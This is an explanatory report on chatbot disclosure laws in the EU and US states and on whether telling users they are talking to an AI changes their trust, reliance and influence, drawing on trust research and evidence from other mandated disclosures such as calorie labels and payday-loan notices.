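# Does Telling Users They Are Talking to an AI Change Their Trust?

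## What the disclosure rules require and the argument behind them

A chatbot disclosure law requires whoever offers a conversational AI system to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The European Union has applied such a rule since 2 August 2026 under its AI Act. Twelve US states have passed laws with a similar requirement for companion chatbots, which are built to sustain an ongoing personal relationship with the user, though several of these laws reach well beyond companion chatbots. One of the reasons lawmakers give for requiring disclosure is that people who know they are dealing with an AI will have a more appropriate level of trust in it than people who do not know. Experiments can test this claim, which may hold only for some people and some products.

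The answer matters for decisions legislators are making now. Nine of the twelve state laws do not apply until 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), from a nonprofit working on data protection and AI governance, counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. If notices work as their supporters expect, they protect people with very little burden. If they do not, a legislature that requires only a notice leaves users with roughly the same protection as before and risks everyone considering the problem solved.

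### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their AI systems so that people who interact with them are informed that they are dealing with an AI. This information must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than the first interaction. Providers are the companies, public bodies and other developers that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. Those based outside the Union are also covered if people inside it use their system's output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain the rule in more detail. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them for the bodies that will enforce it.

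The disclosure duty applies to AI systems that are meant for two-way exchange with people and deal with them directly. It covers customer-service chatbots, but not spam filters, which nobody converses with, or tools that help a human representative write to a customer. It also covers AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts, and the Commission wants those agents to also disclose whom they act for.

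The Act exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. It also exempts cases in which a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that the other party is an AI. The European Commission would confine this second exception to cases where "there is almost no doubt left". It would cover a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but not a lifelike robotic pet or a helpdesk chatbot that people might take for a human. General public awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if its system is open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who would be less likely to realise they are dealing with an AI.

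That last condition seems to require a notice on practically any general-purpose chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, even those whose users went looking for an AI and so learn nothing new from the notice.

Providers may choose how to give the notice. The Commission's examples include a banner near the text box reading "You are interacting with an AI system", a greeting in which the chatbot introduces itself as AI, a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call, and an AI label at the top of an email that an agent has written. A distinctive tone may support a spoken notice but cannot replace it. Several common practices fall short when a provider uses them alone:

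- a line in the terms and conditions;
- a watermark that only software can read;
- the bare word "assistant", which could describe a human;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", which leaves the user to work out what that means.

The system must also identify itself whenever a user asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

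The Commission warns that people get used to notices and stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness", and it considers a single prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. Yet it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions, health and financial advice, and services that children use. The two pieces of advice are in tension, because a person who talks to a companion every evening is also the most likely to stop seeing the notice.

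A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. These include many of the best-known chatbots.

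The European Commission says the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about the system's output, avoid relying on it too much, and "calibrate their trust in the content and the interactions accordingly". Calibrated trust is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. The Commission offers no evidence in its guidelines that a notice produces this kind of trust.

### The state laws

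The American forerunner is California's bot law of 2018. It made it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose was to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who disclosed the bot was not liable, so disclosure served as a defence against something close to a fraud charge. The law did not require a company to disclose its bot if it had no intent to deceive.

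Later laws dropped the intent requirement. Maine's requires a clear disclosure whenever a bot used in trade may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff need not prove that the bot misled anyone (DLA Piper, 2026). Some companion-chatbot laws go further and require the notice even when nobody could doubt that they are talking to a bot. New York's, in force since November 2025, is the plainest example. It requires the operator to state "that the user is not communicating with a human" at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025).

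Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws contain a duty of this kind. The laws differ in which chatbots they cover and in whether the notice depends on a risk of confusion. The table follows a comparison that two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), published in July in *Chatbot Laws*.

| State | Chatbots covered | When an adult user must get a notice | In force from |
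|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Always | 5 November 2025 |
| California | Able to sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 2026, on signing |
| Colorado | Any conversational AI open to the public | Always | 1 January 2027 |
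| Connecticut | Able to sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 January 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Always | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Able to sustain a relationship | Always | 1 January 2027 |
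| Georgia | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Always | 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho | Any conversational AI open to the public | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | Any conversational AI open to the public | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | Any conversational AI open to the public | If a reasonable person would take it for human | 1 July 2027 |

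The laws differ in coverage more than their wording suggests. A law about chatbots "able" to sustain a relationship probably covers many general-purpose assistants, since these can remember earlier conversations and will act as a friend if a user wants one. A law about chatbots "designed" for a relationship typically covers only systems that also ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so a product that never does this may fall outside it. Lawyers do not always agree on which group a statute belongs to. Tobey and colleagues, for example, put Connecticut with the states that cover almost any conversational system.

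Unlike the European rule, the state laws bind the business that offers the chatbot to users (the operator), even if another company trained the model. Six states also make operators repeat the notice to adults during long sessions. In most states, operators must notify children even when they would not have to notify an adult. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from contradicting the notice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a chatbot contradicts the notice if it claims to be human when a user asks. New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Penalties in several states start at $1,000 per violation, while Colorado sets $5,000 per violation and counts each output as a separate violation. In California, Oregon and Washington, users can also bring their own lawsuits.

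Two states already on the list enacted further statutes in the autumn of 2026. California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September. It keeps the conditional notice for all users (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), and from July 2027 it requires operators to give children a notice and reinforce it periodically during long conversations. Most of the law concerns other requirements, including risk assessments before release, independent audits, and a duty either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York's governor signed the second statute on 28 October. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 and does not change the existing notice duty (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, believes states are moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating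 how chatbots work (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

The reasoning behind the state notices resembles the Commission's. *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that lawmakers want users to understand when they are interacting with an automated system, so that they are not misled about "the limitations of the interaction". Companion chatbots raise the further worry that people who know at the outset that they have opened an app may lose sight of it, because the system converses warmly and remembers what they told it. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes users who may "forget they are interacting with software".

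### Identity notices and other notices

The European rule and the state laws both require an identity notice, a statement that the user is dealing with an AI and not a human. The notice does not cover the AI's aims or reliability. When an operator repeats it during a conversation or at fixed intervals, it is called a reminder. The wording may be identical, but the notice at the start is meant to inform people who do not know they are dealing with an AI, while a reminder is mostly for people who once knew and may have stopped thinking about it.

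An intent notice states what the chatbot has been set up to achieve, and for whom. Suppose a shop's chatbot steers customers toward the products with the highest margin. The identity notice "You are talking to an AI" is true but leaves out the margins, while an intent notice would read "This assistant recommends the products on which we earn most." Neither Article 50(1) nor the notice duty that the states share requires this second notice, though the Commission does ask that agents disclose for whom they act.

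Other paragraphs of Article 50 cover finished content. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events, and must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. They must label a deepfake even if it already carries the provider's hidden mark, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An experiment in which a label lowers trust in a news story is only indirect evidence about a notice on a chatbot. Readers of the story judge a fixed text, and often also the person or newspaper that chose to have a machine write it, whereas chatbot users see the notice and then have a conversation in which every reply gives them new reasons for trust or doubt.

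### The argument in four premises

Between showing someone a sentence about AI and giving that person well-calibrated trust lie several steps, and neither the guidelines nor the statutes set them out. Written down, the argument needs four premises:

1. Without a notice, many users would not know that they are dealing with an AI.
2. People who know trust the system differently from people who do not.
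3. That difference shows in what they believe and do.
4. It brings their trust closer to what the system deserves.

The first premise, that users don't know they are talking to an AI, will hold for some products and not others. It is plausible for a voice on the telephone and much less so for an app that advertises itself as an AI girlfriend. Legislators have in effect disagreed about how much this matters. Seven of the twelve states require a notice to adults only where a reasonable person would be fooled. The other five require it regardless, and the EU comes close to doing the same because it interprets "obvious" so strictly. Where users already know, a notice can still work, but only by reminding them, which is a weaker mechanism than telling them something new.

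In the second premise, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will serve one's goal when the outcome is uncertain. Under this premise, trust could rise or fall. Some people may trust a machine less because it cannot care about them, while others may trust it more because they assume it has no interests of its own. If a notice affects these two groups in opposite ways, average trust could stay the same even though many individuals' trust changes.

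The third premise is needed because people do not always act in line with their attitudes. A user may mark "trust somewhat less" on a questionnaire and follow the advice anyway. The relevant outcomes are reliance, which means acting on what a system says, whatever one's attitude to it, and influence, which means the change a conversation makes in a person's beliefs, intentions or choices. A law that lowers trust scores without changing reliance or influence does not protect users from bad advice.

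Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise. An identity notice gives no information about reliability, since the same notice appears on good systems and bad ones. Suppose one medical chatbot is right in nine answers out of ten and another in five, and users follow seven answers in ten from each. A notice that lowers the figure to six for both brings users' trust closer to the worse chatbot's accuracy but further from the better one's. To bring trust closer to accuracy for both, the notice would have to lower trust in the worse chatbot and raise it in the better one.

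Defenders of disclosure reply that users already have beliefs about AI. A user may know that chatbots invent sources, or that a program carries no professional liability, and can apply that knowledge after learning that the helpful "Emma" is software. On this view, the notice only tells users which of their existing beliefs apply, so its value depends on two things that can be tested: how accurate those beliefs are, and whether people use them during a conversation.

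The argument from trust fails if any one of its premises is false, but other arguments for disclosure may still hold. The European Commission also wants the transparency rules to reduce impersonation and fraud, and it appeals to autonomy and human dignity. Someone who believes people have a right to know what they are talking to would keep the notice even if it had no measurable effect on trust or anything else.

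### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on the second and third premises usually compare a group that sees a notice with a group that does not. Researchers often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). Suppose people rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 7. The group without a notice averages 5.0, the group with one averages 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. A random person from the group without the notice would be more trusting than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

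A study may find no clear difference because the notice has little or no effect, or because the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect they would care about, say 0.3 points on the trust scale (*d* = 0.2), then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. Suppose two studies each find a difference of 0.1 points. With 50 people per group, the 90% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so an effect twice the limit remains possible. With 1,000 people per group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.0 to 0.2, which is entirely within the limit. Only the larger study supports the conclusion that the notice made no difference worth caring about.

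## What it means for trust to change

If a notice lowers the average score on a trust scale by 0.3 points, users may have concluded that the chatbot makes more mistakes than they had thought. They may instead suspect the motives of the company behind it, or enjoy talking to it less. These changes affect users' behavior differently, and some may not affect it at all.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and influence

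Researchers who study trust in AI mostly take their definition from one of two papers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the same sense it has in the argument for notices, and adds that the person must have something to lose. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about relationships at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

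Suppose a man believes that a chatbot's tax advice is probably right but will not use it to file his return, because a mistake would be expensive. He trusts the chatbot by Lee and See's definition, which treats trust as an attitude, but not by Mayer and colleagues' definition, which treats it as a willingness to depend on another party. *Trust Us*, a conference paper, connects the two by describing how people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive to arrive at that willingness. The attitude is the better measure of a notice's effect, because a notice gives users information about the chatbot but not about what they stand to lose. Mayer and colleagues' definition also fits software awkwardly because it applies only to a party that seems to act of its own will. By that definition, a user who regards a chatbot as a mere tool could not trust it at all.

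Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It is how well the chatbot actually serves the user's goal, and a notice leaves it unchanged.

Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions such as reliance if circumstances allow. A notice supplies a belief ("this is software") at the start of this sequence. The user may then trust the answer less and intend to check it, but paste it into an email unchecked because the deadline is in ten minutes. Reliance also depends on other factors, including workload, time and people's confidence in their own abilities. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average.

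Influence and reliance can occur separately. A woman who has already decided to switch banks may rely on a chatbot's instructions for closing her account, even though the chatbot did not influence her decision. Another user may think less of her bank after talking to a chatbot but do nothing about it, so the chatbot has influenced her without her relying on it.

### Trust in what, and in whom

People can trust a chatbot's competence without trusting its intentions. Mayer and colleagues list three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See describe the equivalents for machines as performance (how reliably the system does its job), process (whether its methods suit the job) and purpose (why its designers built it). A shop chatbot that recommends high-margin products may have access to every specification in the catalogue and still give poor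 advice. A customer who learns that it is software might trust its recall of those specifications more but be less confident that it has customers' interests at heart.

Many trust questionnaires would not detect a change in which one aspect of trust rises and another falls. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a questionnaire with twelve statements, including that the system is deceptive, that it has integrity, that it is reliable and that the user is familiar with it. If a notice raises the rating for reliability by one point and lowers the rating for integrity by one point, the average stays the same.

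Trust in a chatbot's intentions is largely trust in the company that configures it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a participant questionnaire on whether an AI system is competent at checking claims, whether it is honest, and whether someone developed it to act in users' best interest. The last question is about the developer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that scores AI companies, including on whether they put safety over profits, separately from technologies such as chatbots and robots.

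It is hard to tell whether people trust a chatbot for its own qualities or because they trust the institution behind it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more and noticed fewer invented facts in its answers, although both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The difference held among the 68 who had never switched to another model. Trust in the university could have carried over to its chatbot. But the university also kept chats out of model training and used a setting that makes answers less random, while ChatGPT constantly displayed a warning about mistakes. If the university's reputation explained the gap, we would expect a larger gap among people who trusted the university more, but the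 study did not detect one.

### How researchers measure each one

| What researchers record | What it is meant to show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a trust scale | Trust | The average can hide opposite changes in trust in competence and in motives |
| Whether people follow advice | Reliance | They may have agreed already, or had nowhere else to turn |
| Opinions before and after a conversation | Influence | A change of opinion may be too small to change a decision |
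| Purchases | Influence on choices | Price and need also affect what people buy |
| Return visits | Continued reliance | People also come back out of habit or for entertainment |

Rating scales do measure something real. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and also predict whether people intend to rely on it. But the review cautions that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

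Behavioural measures also have problems. The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the user's final answer matches the AI's. But on yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses at random without looking at the AI's answers will still match about half of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found that 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice. Researchers can then count how often people change their answers. This avoids mistaking prior agreement for trust, but few chatbot users at home answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer.

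Records of real conversations are more natural but show only what people type. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. The remaining users include some who fully believed the answer and some who looked it up elsewhere without saying so.

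Two measures of trust may also give different results because they concern different risks. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted a chatbot and whether its information was correct. They also played a game with 100 points that were worth money. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent to the AI, and the AI decided how much to send back. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so someone could reasonably believe everything it says about history and still send it nothing.

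Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured trust, influence and reliance in the same 407 people. Participants read that experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. They approved or rejected this budget, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts. Afterwards they voted on the budget and rated their confidence in the experts again.

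In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who rated the chatbot as more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust (roughly, comfort in relying on it) lost less. These opposite associations were almost equal in size, so a single trust score could have shown no link with influence. A warmer tone and references to the user's job and hobbies each made the chatbot less persuasive when used alone, but neither detectably changed how many people reversed their decision. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI rated the chatbot's competence lower but followed it more. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so they cannot tell whether it caused any of these results. Their results do show that an AI notice could change one outcome without changing the others, and some experiments with such notices have found that trust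 and influence did not change together.

### Three users who are hard to classify

Some people follow a chatbot's advice even though they say they don't trust it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a cybersecurity chatbot. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly swapped in a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Twelve participants followed at least some of the bad advice. Four participants rated their trust in the chatbot very low but still completed the task with its help. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, applied the chatbot's settings with "little confidence in their correctness".

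This is low trust with high reliance, which the definitions allow. Mayer and colleagues note that people may cooperate with someone they don't trust if they lack alternatives. The participants had no internet access and were not using their own laptop, so this behaviour may well be less common outside the study. But a notice that lowered their ratings further would have done little to protect them.

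Conversely, a user can like a chatbot and still check everything it says. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and nearly all frequent chatbot users. Satisfaction averaged 4.2 out of 5, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Trust and checking were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01, where −1 would mean that more trusting people always check less). But the survey measured each with a single question, and the correlation moved to −0.12 when Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every item, so a weak link remains possible.

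Users like a chatbot when they enjoy using it, whereas they trust it when they expect a good result. A user who checks everything uses the chatbot for a draft and other sources for the facts, so she risks little and needs little trust. A company that counted her daily visits would wrongly conclude that she depends on the chatbot's answers.

Some users confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) suggests that people feel less self-conscious with a chatbot, so they feel psychologically safe and tell it more. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, heard something similar from eight computer-science graduate students. The students thought more highly of their teaching assistants' knowledge than of AI's, but avoided asking the assistants for fear of looking incompetent. One student used AI more than was probably wise because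 they could check things "privately without anyone judging me".

Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show why a single trust score would describe such a user badly. Someone may confide in a chatbot while doubting its competence, and may be right that it will not gossip or think less of them. They are vulnerable because a company may store the conversation, and they may trust that company far more than it deserves. A notice that the chatbot is an AI would confirm the belief that led them to confide.

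### Less trust is not the same as better trust

Lee and See distinguish two kinds of poorly calibrated trust. Overtrust exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe two properties of trust that matter for chatbots. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. Specificity is whether trust follows changes in one system's performance over time or differences within it, as when a chatbot explains grammar well but invents sources.

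The importance of telling good answers from bad ones is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user who ignores its answer is right half the time. If she follows 95% of all its answers, she accepts 76 right ones and 19 wrong ones. She answers the other five questions herself and gets 2.5 of them right on average, for a total of 78.5. Now suppose a notice changes how often she follows the chatbot:

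| The user follows | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Own answers that are right | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of all answers | 76 | 19 | 2.5 | 78.5 |
| 75% of all answers | 60 | 15 | 12.5 | 72.5 |
| 95% of right answers, 55% of wrong ones | 76 | 11 | 6.5 | 82.5 |

A general loss of trust leaves her with six fewer correct answers. She avoids four of the chatbot's errors but also rejects 16 answers that were right, and her own judgement is not good enough to make up for it. If she instead becomes doubtful mainly when the chatbot is wrong, she gains four correct answers. She also gets more right than the 80 she would get by accepting everything.

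The share of answers people follow can show that they treat a good chatbot and a bad one alike, but not whether they accept the right answers. In the table, following 75% of answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time produces the worst result, even though it looks better calibrated than following 95% because 75% is closer to 80%.

General distrust is sometimes the better policy. If the chatbot were right on only 40 questions, cutting the share she follows from 95% to 75% would raise her total from 40.5 to 42.5. Even with the better chatbot, the cut would break even if an error taken from the chatbot did two and a half times as much harm as one of her own, and it would be worthwhile if the error did more harm than that, as bad advice on drug doses might. The benefit of selective doubt also depends on what she knows. If she could answer only one in five of the questions that the chatbot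 gets wrong, avoiding eight more of its errors would gain her 1.6 correct answers instead of four.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. If a user loses trust in all advice, they might accept 15 wrong answers instead of 19 but also reject more right ones. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would count this as a success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that two of three changes to a chatbot's answers reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, while a constant disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on one of two tasks. To find out whether a notice improves trust, an experiment needs a chatbot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If its advice is always bad, any notice that makes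 people more suspicious will appear to work.

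## When mandated disclosure changes what buyers and sellers do

Chatbot notices are a new form of mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give people information and leave the decision to them. Governments have long imposed this duty on food makers, lenders, carmakers and companies that sell shares, so researchers have had decades to measure the results. Buyers ignore some disclosures almost completely and respond slightly to others, and in a few cases sellers seem to have changed the product.

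### The dispute over disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, have attacked mandated disclosure laws since they circulated *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). In the published article, they attribute the failure to the politics that lead legislatures to pass these laws, the incentives of the businesses that must carry them out, and the limited ability of ordinary people to use what they receive. They argue that these laws often harm the people they are meant to help. Ben-Shahar (2014), presenting the pair's book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to work out which problems need a serious regulatory response and then which response would help.

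Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, are more hopeful, but they don't think information works by itself. They argue that people have to factor the new information into their choices, and the businesses that disclose it then have to factor people's reactions into how they operate. Biases can disrupt this process, and so can businesses that game the rules.

The two sides disagree partly because they define success differently. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly ask whether disclosure informs people and improves their decisions, and by that standard a label that hardly anyone reads has failed. Fung and colleagues also count what the seller does, so a label that few people read could still succeed if the manufacturer changes the recipe before printing the label.

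Each side also favours different examples. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, says Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by passing over many cases in which disclosure does seem to work. The individual cases are more useful here than an overall verdict on disclosure, because a notice that the user is talking to an AI resembles some of them much more than others.

### What buyers do with the information

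Software licences are the critics' best example. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

A few careful readers are unlikely to protect other software buyers, although opponents of regulation sometimes argue that they do because sellers do not want to lose them. If 10,000 people visit a shop in a month, 10 to 20 open the licence. Even if half of those leave because of an unfair clause, the shop loses at most ten customers, so it will keep any clause worth more than ten sales.

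*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tracked 47,399 households across 81 software retailers and found that making licences more prominent raised the likelihood that a visitor would view them by only about 0.36 percent. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, points out that disclosure works only if more people read the contract and reading it affects what they decide. An identity notice meets the first condition far more easily than a licence does, because it is one sentence and nobody has to click on it, but the second condition is harder to meet.

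Calorie labels are easy to read, but they probably have only a small effect on what people choose. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Its main estimate combines 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. For a meal that would otherwise contain 600 kilocalories, people who saw labels selected 11 fewer, a reduction of 1.8%. The effect size is 0.06, less than a third of what researchers conventionally call small. The reviewers rate this evidence as high-certainty, so the effect is probably real and about that size.

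The amount people ate may have fallen by more, about 35 kilocalories. That estimate comes from eight studies with 2,134 participants. Most of the studies were short and took place in laboratories, and the reviewers have little confidence in the estimate.

An average reduction of 11 kilocalories could come from every customer eating slightly less, or from one customer in 20 switching to a dish with 220 fewer kilocalories while the other 19 ignored the label. A small average effect can be worth having across a whole population, especially if labels are cheap. But calorie labels give people a number, next to the food, just before they order, and the typical choice still barely changes. The claim that a single sentence about AI will transform behaviour therefore needs a reason why it would work better than a calorie label.

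Disclosure had a larger effect on payday borrowers. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay from their next pay cheque but often renew. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) reports an experiment with 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores of a national payday lending chain. The information was on the outside of the envelope that held the borrower's cash, according to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013). One version showed the total dollar fees for someone who keeps renewing the loan, another compared the loan's annual interest rate with that of other kinds of credit, and a third described how long borrowers typically take to repay.

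The dollar version shows a cost that borrowers can easily overlook. For example, a borrower might take out a $300 loan with a $45 fee every two weeks and think of the price as $45. After renewing it for three months, she has paid about six fees, or $270, and still owes the $300. The loan's annual rate is 390%, which sounds alarming but doesn't show how many dollars she will pay.

J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* reports how much each version reduced borrowing per pay cycle, compared with borrowers who did not receive the information:

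| Information on the envelope | Reduction per pay cycle | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees added up in dollars | $55 | 23% |
| Annual rate beside other kinds of credit | $38 | 16% |
| How borrowers typically repay | $28 | 12% |

Bertrand and Morse also measured whether people took out any further payday loans, and found that the dollar version caused an 11% drop over the next four months. Most of the borrowing continued, and they do not take a position on whether better disclosure is enough to solve the problem. The lender in the experiment did not try to counteract the message, which, according to Credit Slips, seriously limits what the results can predict. A lender under a permanent legal duty could print the required figures and put "Low monthly payments!" above them in larger type.

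Information can also push people towards a worse choice. *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004) tested a disclosure that the US housing department had proposed for mortgage brokers, who arrange loans from other companies. It focused on a payment that, according to the Federal Trade Commission, lenders make to brokers when a loan carries an above-par interest rate. Although this information was true and relevant to a possible conflict of interest, in a controlled experiment with over 500 recent mortgage customers it confused people and led a significant share to choose a more expensive loan than they needed to. Participants became biased against brokers' loans even when these cost the same as a direct lender's or less.

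For example, suppose a broker's loan costs $4,000 in total, including $1,500 for the broker, and a direct lender's loan costs $4,500. The $1,500 is already in the $4,000, so it should not affect the choice. But a customer who sees a payment to the broker on one form and no such line on the other may well conclude that the direct lender is the honest one.

The same researchers, Lacko and Pappalardo, later found that existing mortgage forms left many customers unaware of key costs and that redesigned forms made those costs easier to recognise. In their study of 819 customers, 80% of those who saw the new form answered at least 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% of those who saw the existing one, National Mortgage News reports. The new form greatly improved understanding, but these results don't show whether customers would choose cheaper loans.

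### What sellers do when buyers can see

The effects described so far all depend on buyers reading a disclosure and acting on it. Disclosure can also lead sellers to change the product, because people will be able to see what is in it. Buyers can then benefit without reading anything.

Since January 2006, for example, American manufacturers have had to state how much trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, their packaged foods contain. The Food and Drug Administration predicted that the labels would prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year. It expected part of the benefit to come from manufacturers reformulating margarine, which would also help buyers who never read the label.

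Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), a university news report on an analysis of food-labelling research, says that manufacturers changed two components in response to labels, trans fat and sodium. Dariush Mozaffarian, one of the researchers, notes that both are additives, which may be easier to alter than calories or naturally occurring fat. The researchers found no consistent difference between mandatory and voluntary labels, or between designs such as traffic lights and lists of nutrients. This suggests that the effect of disclosure on sellers depends greatly on whether they have something they can readily change.

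The American rule also rewarded manufacturers by letting them print "0 g trans fat" on the front of the packet if a serving contained less than half a gram. This gave them a clear target, but it also let them stop just below the limit. A person who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each would consume two grams of trans fat from packets labeled "0 g". Manufacturers also faced pressure from outside the labeling rule, since Denmark had shown in 2003 that a government could ban the ingredient.

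The most famous evidence that sellers respond comes from Los Angeles, and it has not held up well. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months the county had introduced hygiene grades, which restaurants had to display in their windows once their city adopted the rule. Restaurants elsewhere in the county could choose whether to display them. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions to see what changed. They reported three effects:

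- inspection scores rose by about 5%;
- a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more revenue than it would have with a B;
- hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

Inspection scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness shown in hospital figures to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. They found that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of that fall.

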